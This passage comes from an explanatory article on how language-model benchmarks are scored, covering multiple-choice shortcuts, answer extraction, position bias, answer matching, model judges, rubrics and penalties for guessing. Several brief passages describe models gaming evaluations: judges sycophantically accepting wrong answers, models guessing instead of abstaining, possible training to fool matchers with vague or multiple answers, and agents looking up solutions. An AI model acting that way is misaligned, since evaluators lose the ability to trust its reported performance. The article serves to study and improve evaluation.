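MMLU-Pro added answer options to make guessing harder, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of them, and a model can apparently learn to tell these wrong options from the original answers. TruthfulQA v2 reduced the options to two after outside researchers showed that a simple program could score almost 80% on the older version without reading the questions.

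Subtracting 41 points from every MMLU-Pro score would be a mistake, because the fine-tuned model had practised on many items from the same source, which most models tested on MMLU-Pro presumably have not done. When the researchers only prompted Qwen3-4B, it scored 23% from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues also caution that a model that sees the question might not use these shortcuts. Their experiment shows that a model can score highly without the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure, but it can't show how a particular model got its score.

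Balepur and colleagues tested 12 models on 1,000 multiple-choice items from each of three benchmarks, both with the question and with only the answer options. All the models scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Letting models reason before answering raised accuracy in 27 of 36 comparisons when they saw the whole item, but in only 15 of 36 when they saw just the options.

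The researchers then sorted 180 of the choices-only explanations by strategy. Some relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, models recalled relevant facts, discarded false statements, noticed what the options had in common or tried to work out the missing question. When models tried to infer the question on ARC, their guess matched the real one 83% of the time if they got the item right and 9% of the time if they got it wrong. Balepur and colleagues argue that choices-only success isn't always a flaw, because working out a question from its answers takes some knowledge of the subject. Written explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer, though these passed three standard checks.

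A model might also recognise the options from its training data. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) asked models to reconstruct medical questions from the options, and the strongest model reconstructed about one in four. The models stayed accurate on the questions they could not reconstruct, which suggests that memory doesn't explain most of their scores.

GPQA describes explicit steps to stop models from working out answers from the options alone, so models A and B may have gained little from such shortcuts. The company could check by running both models on the 198 sets of options without the questions. A result near 50 correct answers would be reassuring, while a much higher one would be a reason to examine the items and the models' explanations.

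### Working out which option a model chose

Software can record a model's choice by reading the probability of each letter or by searching the written reply for an answer. Verma compared these two methods. A third method presents the question without the list of options, calculates the probability the model assigns to the text of each option as a continuation of the question, and selects the most probable one. Evaluators usually adjust for length, since longer texts are less probable.

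*Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared letter probability with text probability on the same questions and the same 22 models. The average score on MMLU was 63.6% with letter probability and 40.1% with text probability. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene, the average was 34.4% with letter probability and 70.8% with text probability.

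The kind of question seems to explain the difference. "Which option best describes a renewable energy source?" makes sense only if the model can compare the options. A scene in which a man pushes down the lever of a toaster has a natural next sentence, and language models are trained to predict what comes next. The type of model also matters, since models trained only to continue text tend to do better with text probability, and models trained to follow instructions tend to do better with a lettered list. *FIN-bench-v2*, a set of Finnish benchmarks, therefore supplies its tasks in both forms (Kytöniemi, Piha et al., 2025).

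Current models usually write out some reasoning before they answer, so letter probability is unsuitable and the evaluator has to find the chosen option in the text. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) had people read 1,000 replies from eight small models and record the option given in each. They then measured how well automatic methods agreed with the readers, using Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected measure (100 means perfect agreement).

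| Method | Free reply | Step-by-step reasoning | Fixed answer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probability | 74.7 | not applicable | 94.1 |
| Search for set phrases | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 |
| xFinder-Llama, a model trained to extract answers | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 |
| Another human reader | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 |

A fixed format makes the methods agree, but it can restrict the reasoning that helps a model answer correctly. On science and mathematics questions, when xFinder extracted the answers, the average score was 47.2% with step-by-step reasoning and 43.6% with the fixed format. The phrase search missed much of this gain because it found no answer in 11.3% of the step-by-step replies.

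Using a model to extract answers introduces new errors. In one reply, a tested model argued that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then concluded "B. Africa". The human readers counted such contradictory replies as having no valid answer, but xFinder usually recorded a letter. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies of this type, and xFinder-Llama flagged only 1.9% of them as invalid. In other tests, when a reply chose no option, xFinder often supplied the correct letter itself, so the tested model got credit for an answer it hadn't given. All eight tested models were small, and stronger ones probably contradict themselves less. A careful evaluator would still read a sample of replies, as Wang and colleagues did.

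### The order of the options

A model that knows the answer should choose it wherever it appears in the list. Early language models often didn't. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites work from that period in which reordering the options cut performance by 13% to 75%. Researchers disagreed about whether models favoured certain letters or certain positions.

Newer models' scores vary much less with the position of the correct answer, at least in English. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran MMLU four times, with every correct answer at A, then at B, C and D. The gap between the best and worst run reached 56.9 points in one set-up for the tiny Qwen3-1.7B. For DeepSeek-V4, it was 8.1 points when the model answered directly and 1.5 when it reasoned step by step. For GPT-5.2, it was 3.6 points either way, but in Chinese it was 20.8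 even with step-by-step reasoning. Li and colleagues call models with extended reasoning "nearly immune" to position bias, though they tested this on only two models, both from DeepSeek.

A model's overall accuracy can stay steady even when its answers to individual questions change with the order of the options. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, put the options of 1,140 MMLU questions through every rotation and counted the questions on which a model's choice changed at least once. GPT-4.1 mini changed its choice on 20.3% of the questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 22.5%. Claude's accuracy still hardly depended on the position of the correct answer, because its changes in different directions cancelled out.

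Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show exactly how these measures are related. If each option appears once in every position, a question on which the model never wavers adds one answer to each letter. Only the questions on which it changes its mind can make the letters uneven, so

$$\text{unevenness of letters} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{positional skew}.$$

Unevenness here is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's choice changes, and the skew is the standard deviation of the letters' shares on those questions alone. Suppose one model changes its choice on 10% of questions and always answers A on those, while another changes its choice on 40% but answers A only 43.75% of the time on those. If their other answers are evenly spread, both models will answer A 32.5% of the time overall.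 A single bias score would make them look alike, although the second is far less consistent.

A model with high accuracy can still change its answer to many questions when the options are reordered. If 84.8% were model A's average over four rotations, 120 of its 792 answers would be wrong. Each question on which its answer changed would include at least one of those errors, so its answer could change on as many as 120 of the 198 questions. In practice, across the 41 models and 12 benchmarks that Ok and colleagues studied, more accurate models changed their answers much less. But the company asked each question once, with the options in one order, and a different order might well change a lead of six.

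The two main remedies are to estimate a model's general preference for each letter and divide it out, which mostly reduces the skew, and to combine the model's answers to several orderings of the options. Ok and colleagues found that combining each ordering with its reverse removed about a third of the wavering, partly by producing the same wrong answer each time. Both methods, as they applied them, need the model's letter probabilities, which commercial providers rarely disclose. Evaluators without those probabilities can still shuffle the options and either average the scores or take a majority vote of the answers.

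Shuffling the options also helps because correct answers may be unevenly distributed across positions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models which write multiple-choice questions seldom put the correct answer at D. A tested model that avoids D would score higher on such questions. However, options such as "all of the above" have to stay last. In Hanna and Feng's sample, an option of this type was correct on 41 questions, and it was at D on 37 of them.

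### Why evaluators keep the format

Frederick Kelly devised multiple-choice questions in the 1910s so that teachers could mark reading tests quickly, and speed remains their main attraction. Two evaluators with the same extracted answer letters and the same key will also always get the same score, because neither has to judge whether an answer is close enough. Nor can a model gain marks by writing at length or flattering a grader. Chandak and colleagues want to replace multiple choice, but they suggest reporting it alongside other scores because a model that excels only when another model marks its answers would arouse suspicion.

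Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, think multiple choice suits tests of reading comprehension and of whether a model can tell true statements from false ones. Some real tasks also consist of choosing, such as ranking search results or judging which of two replies is better. A multiple-choice score is fairly direct evidence of ability at these tasks.

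A multiple-choice score is weaker evidence for most of what people do with chatbots. Balepur and colleagues estimate that at most 7.2% of the requests in one collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare something, whereas 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 were multiple choice. The format is also poorly suited to matters of opinion. One item asks how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and passing, with the options "relieved", "accomplished" and "proud". The answer key lists "accomplished", but all three are reasonable.

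### Repairs from educational testing

Balepur and colleagues argue that AI researchers have ignored a century of experience with school exams. Examiners have developed rules for writing questions, which also help to catch faulty ones. One rule, which the car engine question broke, is that all the options should be of the same kind. Balepur and colleagues add that the same person or program should write the correct answers and the distractors, so that style doesn't give the answer away. HellaSwag combined human-written endings with model-written distractors and has the highest choices-only accuracy they know of.

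Removing such clues afterwards is difficult. Other researchers made GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, and models prompted with only the options did worse on it. But the model that Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

A contrast set tests whether a model relies on shortcuts, without removing them, by pairing questions that have identical options but different answers. For example, with the options "the sun" and "rain", one question asks what some aerosols block to lower temperatures, and the other asks what increases moisture. A model that relies on the options alone will answer both the same way and get one wrong. In a 2024 experiment with such pairs, Balepur and Rudinger found no model that ranked highly because of shortcuts, which supports the caution about the choices-only results.

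Item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use, helps to find the questions worth keeping. It estimates each model's ability together with each question's difficulty and how well the question separates strong models from weak ones. If only one of ten models gets a question right and that model is the best of the ten, the question is probably just hard, but if that model is the worst, the answer key may be wrong. The success rate is 10% in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

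Evaluators could also change the scoring to discourage guessing, such as by asking how confident a model is in each option, by letting it cross out options until it is unsure, or by deducting marks for wrong answers. Exam boards seldom do this, partly because it makes students anxious, but Balepur and colleagues don't think that concern applies to language models.

Their larger proposals change what the model has to produce. In one, it chooses an option and explains why. Asked what heat, light and sound are forms of, a model might choose "fuel" but write that all three are forms of energy. An examiner could then see that the model had the fact right but picked the wrong option. However, someone would have to grade the explanations, and models can write convincing explanations for wrong answers. The other proposal, which exam boards call constructed response, removes the options and asks for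 a short answer. The model can then no longer eliminate options, work back from them or pick the odd one out. The evaluator first has to rewrite questions that begin "Which of these" and decide which wordings of an answer count as correct.

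## How open-ended answers are scored

Most open-ended questions can be answered correctly in more wordings than anyone could list. Scoring methods therefore use something easier to check against, such as a reference answer, a rating from another model or the result of running a program. That choice largely determines what mistakes a scoring method makes.

### Exact match

The simplest method compares the response with a stored answer character by character, usually after software strips out capitals, spaces and punctuation. If the stored answer to the calendar question is "60", then "sixty days" fails. The evaluator can add more variants to the list, but some model will eventually give the correct answer in a form that isn't on it, such as "eight weeks and four days".

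Exact match suits answers that are normally written only one way, such as a product code or a whole number on its own line. It can reject correct answers in mathematics, where the same number can be written as 1/2, 0.5 or 2/4. Programs such as MATH-Verify apply the rules of algebra to decide whether two expressions are equal.

Nearly all the errors are correct answers marked as wrong. This makes scores too low, especially for models that tend to write full sentences. Anyone who has the responses can check for this by reading 20 or 30 that the software marked as wrong. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions in other formats for *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*. They considered this kind of matching too brittle for the open-ended versions, so they had language models mark the answers.

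### Answer matching

In answer matching, the second language model, or matcher, receives the question, the reference answer and the response. It doesn't need to be able to answer the question itself, so a small model can do the job. In their prompt, Chandak and colleagues instruct the matcher to accept a response that is more specific than the reference, such as "Labrador" for "dog", and to reject one that leaves out part of the reference. Numbers must be within 1% of the reference. The matcher must judge only whether the response matches the reference, not whether it is correct.

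The details of such rules can change marks. Under the 1% rule, an answer of 61 days fails when the reference is 60, because it is 1.7% off. But if the reference were the year 1915, a literal reading of the rule would accept 1905. A hedge such as "59 or 60 days" is also hard to mark, because it includes the reference and the prompt allows additional correct answers, but 59 is wrong.

Matching works well when a question has one correct answer that people might phrase differently. When there are several correct answers and the reference gives only one, matching marks the others wrong. If a question asks for the name of a noble gas and the reference is "argon", a model that writes "neon" is marked wrong. An error in the reference can also cause a correct answer to be rejected. An evaluator can find these mistakes by reading the rejected responses, but has to read the accepted ones too to find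 hedged answers that should have been rejected.

### Model judges

A model judge receives the question and the response but no reference answer, so it has to decide from its own knowledge whether the response is correct. This saves the work of writing references, but the judge may be as likely to get a hard science question wrong as the model it is marking.

Judges tend to accept too many wrong responses, which puts their pass rates well above those that people give the same responses. Chandak and colleagues examined the mistakes of two strong judges, DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, and found that over 80% were false positives, in which the judge accepted a response that human graders had marked wrong. The researchers suspect a link with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whatever they are shown.

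For some tasks, judging an answer directly is easier than matching it to a reference answer. If a model is asked to draw a network that contains a loop, for example, checking for the loop is simple. Comparing the drawing with a reference network can be much harder, and a correct drawing may not match the reference.

Evaluators also use judges to compare two pieces of work when there is no right answer. In AA-Briefcase, a test of office projects, Artificial Analysis has judges choose which of two submissions has the better analysis and which looks more professional. The judges are three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to reduce bias towards work by models in the judge's own family. Only one of the three decides each comparison, so the panel spreads the bias across comparisons but doesn't correct any single verdict.

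### Comparing the graders

To find out which method marks best, Chandak and colleagues compared each one's marks with the truth, answer by answer. Simple agreement would be misleading here. If a model gets 70% of its answers right, a grader that marks everything correct will agree with the truth 70% of the time. The researchers therefore use Scott's pi, which has the same scale as kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) but estimates chance agreement from how often the graders mark answers correct:

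$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = m^2 + (1-m)^2.$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of answers on which the two graders agree, and $m$ is the average of the shares they mark correct. $P_e$ is how often they would agree if each marked answers correct at random with probability $m$. For the grader that marks everything correct, $m$ is 0.85 and $P_e$ is 0.745, so $\pi$ is −0.18, slightly worse than chance.

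The first comparison used a small model's (Qwen2.5-7B) answers to the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. It treated MATH-Verify's marks for the written answers as the correct marks.

| How the model answered and who marked it | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Most probable option text, with no list of options shown | 0.07 |
| Standard multiple choice | 0.26 |
| True or false for each option separately | 0.43 |
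| Written answer, DeepSeek V3 as judge | 0.72 |
| Written answer, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters as matcher | 0.97 |
| Written answer, DeepSeek V3 as matcher | 0.98 |

On this test, having the reference answer mattered far more than the size of the grader. In the table, DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. A model about 400 times smaller almost matched the higher score.

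For standard multiple choice, 85% of the disagreements were false positives, in which the model picked the right option for a problem it couldn't solve unaided. The true-or-false method put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but its pi was only 0.43, so it often misjudged which questions the model had answered correctly. That might not matter to someone who wants only the average, but it would mislead a developer who wants to know which topics the model is weak in.

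MATH is easy to score by matching because its answers are short and a program can compare them. MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond have answers in ordinary language, so two of the researchers marked 800 MMLU-Pro responses and 792 GPQA Diamond responses from four models by hand. They used web search and calculators, and spent about five minutes on the four responses to each GPQA Diamond question.

On both benchmarks, the best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Even Qwen3-4B came close. The judges without a reference did worse, and multiple choice did worse still. The researchers stress that this level of agreement is recent, because older models were poor at matching.

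The human graders were not specialists in every subject, so they too marked responses by comparing them with the reference. That gives matchers an advantage. If a judge correctly accepted an answer that differed from a wrong reference, the study would count that as a mistake. But errors in the references would have to be very common to explain the whole gap, and the methods ranked in the same order on MATH.

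### What happened to scores, rankings and costs

When models had to write their answers to GPQA Diamond questions instead of choosing from options, their accuracy fell by more than 20 points, and the best model scored 60%. These models were from 2025 and earlier, so the drop may be smaller for current ones. But model B's 87.9% is a poor guide to how many of the 198 questions it could answer without seeing the options. A benchmark that looks saturated as multiple choice may also become useful again if the options are removed.

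Rankings also changed when the models wrote their own answers. GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose. Gemma 3 27B and a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA Diamond. Chandak and colleagues think the commercial models gained because their developers optimise them for chat. A buyer who used the multiple-choice rankings to pick a model for chat could therefore have chosen the wrong one. Changing the matcher produced only a few changes in rank, none statistically significant, and the researchers saw no sign that matchers favoured their own answers.

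Answer matching uses a second model to score responses. Across 17 tested models, it cost no more than multiple choice when the second model was DeepSeek V3, and could cost less with Llama 4 Scout. Most of the expense comes from the text that the tested model writes. Models write more when they see options, because they try again or check each option if their first answer isn't listed.

However, many multiple-choice questions don't work without their options. An automatic filter left 5,500 of MMLU-Pro's roughly 12,000 questions. The human graders then checked 800 of those and kept the 493 that were specific enough and had a single correct answer. GPQA Diamond lost a smaller share, with 126 of its 198 questions remaining. MMLU-Pro lost many of its law, psychology and history questions, so the remaining set leans towards science and engineering. Removing the options can therefore weaken content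 validity, even though it gets rid of shortcuts.

Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could game the matcher, for example by giving vague answers or several at once. Nobody had trained the models in the study to score well with a matcher. If answer matching becomes standard, developers will have a reason to train models this way, and the near-human agreement may not last.

### How much marking errors matter

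Liu and colleagues mark answers by a majority vote of three matchers: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On 200 responses, these automatic marks agreed with human ones 95.33% of the time. Pairs of human annotators agreed 91.90% of the time, so the automatic marks were probably about as dependable as one person's.

That is good enough for many purposes, but not for measuring a gap of six questions. On a 198-question test, disagreement on 4.67% of answers would affect about nine per model. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, but not if the matcher is more lenient towards one model's style of writing. Liu and colleagues cite earlier studies that found model graders can be biased, easy to manipulate and inconsistent with themselves.

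A model's score can change when its answers are marked differently, even if the model itself doesn't change. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that mark answers on three of its benchmarks. Most scores on its Intelligence Index moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. The same update corrected the grading of a fourth benchmark, so the new markers may not explain the whole gain. Because the Index averages several benchmarks, a model's score on any one of them can change by more than its Index score does.

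### Expert rubrics

A summary, a legal memo or a piece of medical advice has no single reference answer. Experts can instead write a rubric, a list of what a good response must contain or avoid. A person or a model then checks the response against each item.

Surge AI's benchmark GDP.pdf has 100 tasks based on long professional documents, and its rubrics contain 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task. In Artificial Analysis's version, a model judge is given one criterion at a time, together with the task and the response but not the document. The judge can't look anything up, so the criterion has to contain the facts it needs. If the response includes an invented figure that no criterion mentions, the judge will probably miss it.

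The headline score counts only attempts that meet every criterion. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2%. A model can score this low even if it meets most of the criteria. For example, if it had a 92% chance of meeting each of 13 criteria, independently of the others, it would meet all 13 only 34% of the time. A lawyer who can't use a memo with one serious error may want the strict score, while someone who plans to edit a draft may learn more from the average share of criteria met, which Artificial Analysis also calculates.

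A rubric covers only what its writers thought of. For Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, Artificial Analysis therefore adds a separate check and gives zero to any document with a material hallucination (an invented statement that matters), even if the document meets every criterion. Length can also inflate scores, because a long response has more chances to mention something on the rubric. Artificial Analysis presumably adjusts for length on HealthBench for this reason. HealthBench is a set of health conversations that OpenAI released with rubrics written by physicians. Experts can look for both problems by reading some responses that got full marks.

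Rubric scores from different evaluators may not be comparable even when the rubric is the same. Surge AI and Artificial Analysis both run GDP.pdf, but they use different judges and give models different inputs. Surge AI sends the original files, whereas Artificial Analysis sends extracted text and page images. Artificial Analysis warns readers not to compare the two sets of scores directly.

### Running the code

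Evaluators also run tests on the work of agents. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, has 66 tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a computer. The agent passes a task only if its work passes every test, and the tests run in a separate environment that the agent can't reach.

The same idea works for tasks other than programming, as long as software can inspect the result. AutomationBench-AA gives agents jobs in simulated business apps, such as email and spreadsheets, and checks the final state of the apps. The checks cover objectives that the agent must achieve and guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and must still hold at the end. For example, an agent that emails the right customers but deletes the contact list could get zero for the task.

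No marker has to interpret the answer, but the score depends on the quality of the tests. If the tests are too weak, faulty programs pass, as the calendar function would if no test used a year like 1900. Tests that are too strict fail working programs that differ from what the test writer expected. Tasks deserve a closer look when every strong model fails the same test, as do passing solutions that a programmer would reject.

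Code can pass its tests and still be badly written. FrontierCode 2.0 therefore uses both tests and a rubric to judge whether the people who maintain the software would accept the change. An automated check also scans the record of the agent's actions, and an agent that looked up the solution gets zero.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one mark for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, such as "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that a model therefore maximises its expected score by never abstaining. If its best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing scores $p$ marks on average, while abstaining scores none. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

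"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which DeepSeek V3 was asked three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the paper, and told to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The paper also examines ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine mark answers as either right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a rubric that may rank "I don't know" below a partly invented answer.

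The company reported only how many questions models A and B answered correctly, so A's other 30 responses might have been mistakes or abstentions. Suppose A said "I don't know" 30 times and B gave 24 confident wrong answers. Many users would prefer A. If A had guessed blindly on those 30 questions, it would have gained seven or eight marks on average, enough to overtake B without any improvement in its knowledge.

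Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring helps explain why chatbots still make things up, since developers tune their models to do well on these tests. They argue from incentives and don't measure how many false answers result. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in training, where rewarding a model only for right answers often makes its confidence less accurate and leads to more wrong answers on other kinds of problems.

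Damani and colleagues train the model to state its confidence in each answer and include a Brier score in the reward as a penalty. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence therefore incurs a penalty of 0.81, compared with 0.04 at 20% confidence. In their experiments, this improved both accuracy and the confidence estimates.

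### Charging for wrong answers

A benchmark can discourage guessing by deducting marks for mistakes. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold $t$ and giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can then expect

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

marks if it answers. Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by $1-t$, which is positive, turns that condition into

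$$p(1-t) > (1-p)\,t.$$

Both sides contain $-pt$, which cancels and leaves $p > t$. A model should therefore answer only when its confidence is above the threshold.

A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 mark, and a threshold of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. For 0.75, the formula gives 3, although Kalai and colleagues print 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two-thirds. On a four-option test, a threshold of 0.25 gives a penalty of a third of a mark, so a blind guess earns nothing on average. Model A would then lose 10 marks for its 30 errors and score 158, the same total as under the standard correction for guessing. The difference is that a model given the penalty in advance can abstain.

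Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state the confidence threshold for answering. Otherwise, whether a model that often abstains outscores one that usually guesses depends on a penalty the prompt didn't disclose. They would also add thresholds to established benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if all the others reward guessing. Some exams already deduct marks for wrong answers, including India's JEE for engineering applicants, and the American SAT used to.

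The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the task. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued when it launched its test of factual knowledge that models should never make up facts, but that attempts which might fail are useful in other tasks, such as writing new software. A programmer can run the code and see that it doesn't work, whereas someone who asks for a date may never discover that the answer was wrong. Scoring answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" also ignores how serious a mistake is, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, and leaves out hedged answers such as "sometime in autumn".

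### What a "hallucination rate" counts

Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a test that asks for facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The paper introducing it, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), cites Kalai and colleagues on the reward for guessing. The test's main score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", whose name suggests the share of a model's answers that are made up.

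It is something else. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

The rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all, among those it failed to answer correctly. Because the formula leaves out correct answers, the rate isn't the probability that an answer is false.

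Suppose two models each face 100 questions and give no partial answers.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 30 |
| Wrong | 24 | 14 |
| Abstained | 16 | 56 |
| "Hallucination rate" | 24 of 40 = 60% | 14 of 70 = 20% |
| Share of attempted answers that are wrong | 24 of 84 = 29% | 14 of 44 = 32% |
| Right minus wrong | 36 | 16 |

Y's "hallucination rate" is a third of X's because Y abstains on most of the questions it can't answer. When Y answers, it is slightly more likely than X to be wrong. Y gives fewer wrong answers in total, 14 against 24, but it also gives 30 fewer right ones.

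Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With a penalty of 1 mark for each wrong answer, X scores 36 and Y scores 16. With a penalty of 3, both score −12, and with any larger penalty Y scores higher. So someone checking drug doses might reasonably choose Y, while someone preparing for a pub quiz would choose X.

The real leaderboard has similar contrasts. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 first for both accuracy, with 79%, and the main score, with 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. The "hallucination rate" counts wrong answers as a share of only the questions a model didn't get right, in this case 21%, so its rate must be about 57%. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. In an earlier version of the leaderboard, a model with about a billion parameters had the lowest,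 1%. Such small models presumably can't answer most of the questions correctly and rarely attempt them.

A model that always abstained would never give a wrong answer, so its rate would be 0%. The rate also makes up 5% of the Intelligence Index, and the model would earn all five of those points. It would earn none of the 10 points for accuracy.

On 28 October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) announced that Google's new model led AA-Omniscience. The following week, the headline of Martindale's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called it "the least likely to hallucinate". Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate on the current leaderboard, 4% at its medium setting. Most readers would take the headline to mean that Carbon's answers are the least likely to be false, but a low hallucination rate can't establish that by itself.

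A lower hallucination rate does not always mean fewer wrong answers. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote that GPT-6 Astra "hallucinates half as much" as GPT-5.6 Sol, because the rate had fallen from 92% to 51%, and added that accuracy had not suffered. If accuracy stayed the same, Astra gave about 45% fewer wrong answers, so "half" was fair. But if accuracy had dropped from 60% to 30%, the same fall in the rate would have left the number of wrong answers almost unchanged, at about 36 per 100 questions instead of 37. A journalist who wants to report that a model hallucinates less therefore needs to know how many questions each model got right, got wrong and declined to answer.

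## How much the format changes the result

Researchers can measure the effect of the answer format by giving the same models the same questions in two formats and correcting the multiple-choice scores for guessing. Some of the remaining gap could come from stricter marking or from questions that make no sense without their options. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, found three such questions in a sample of 50 from MMLU. When these were left out, the models' advantage from seeing the options fell from 8.8 points to 6.0.

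The new format may also require another skill. If model B has to write a program that calculates each answer, it can lose marks for bad code even when its chemistry is right. For a fair comparison, evaluators therefore need to check how much the extra skill affects the score.

### Calculations in atmospheric science

Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, made most of these checks. They used an existing benchmark of 670 problems, made from 67 templates with ten sets of numbers each. In the multiple-choice version, the model saw four options and returned a letter. In the program version, it wrote a short Python program without seeing any options. Software ran the program and accepted a result within 5% of the answer key. The researchers tested three of the six models in both versions.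 For the other three, they ran only the program version and took the multiple-choice scores from the benchmark's original paper.

| Model | With options | Corrected for guessing | Computed, within 5% | Computed, within 20% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 92.7% | 60.0% | 61.9% | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.5% | 84.7% | 53.0% | 55.7% | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 84.1% | 43.3% | 45.8% | 38.3 |
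| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 49.6% | 53.0% | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.3% | 51.1% | 27.2% | 29.6% | 21.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 57.0% | 42.7% | 19.3% | 21.9% | 20.8 |

The last column is the corrected option score minus the most lenient computed score. Even after both allowances, the models scored 20 to 39 points higher when given options. Lenient marking made little difference, which means few of the wrong results were close to correct.

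Faulty answer keys made more difference, because a correct calculation is always marked wrong against a wrong key, while a model given the options may still pick the letter in the key. Ran and colleagues had two models look for badly posed templates and two models solve the problems without the key. They rejected a template if both checkers flagged it and the solvers either agreed on an answer other than the key or disagreed with each other. After a final check of units, they had removed 19 of the 67 templates. On the remaining 480 problems, the gap fell to 15.5 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12.1 for GPT-5.5 and 26.7 for DeepSeek-V4-flash. Half of Gemini's original gap had therefore come from errors in the benchmark, and 12 to 27 points is a better estimate of the format's effect than 20 to 39.

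The models' responses suggest why an advantage remains. When a calculation went wrong, a model often reached the same wrong number in both versions, but when it had options it could pick the nearest one, as Gemma 3 did with the entropy question. Some of the gap also comes from marking. If a problem asked for several quantities, the program had to get all of them right, whereas a model choosing a letter could earn the mark even if it would have got one of the quantities wrong.

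Ran and colleagues tested whether having to write code lowered scores by giving models a separate set of 436 problems to answer both in code and in prose. GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning scored 97.6% in code and 95.6% in prose, and the other general-purpose models they compared also differed by no more than about three points. ClimateGPT-13B, a weaker model adapted to climate science, scored 0.8% in code and 3.7% in prose. Having to write code probably explains little of the gap for strong models, though nobody tested the original 670 problems in prose. For the weakest models in the table, the researchers treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of the format.

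### When each format has its own questions

Other studies report even larger falls but don't use the same questions in each format. *EduArt* (Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza, 2026) tested 12 models on 871 art history questions from Italian school exercises and American exams. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.6% on single-answer multiple choice and 23.9% on filling blanks in a text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% on multiple choice and 6.2% on finding the wrong words in a passage. These are different tasks, and all the questions that aren't multiple choice are in Italian.

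The researchers used a regression to separate the effect of format from the effects of language, model and the presence of an image. Compared with single-answer multiple choice, the task of finding wrong words multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.045. A model with a 95% chance of success on multiple choice, or odds of 19 to 1, would have about a 46% chance on the wrong-word task. However, this kind of regression can't correct for one format having harder questions.

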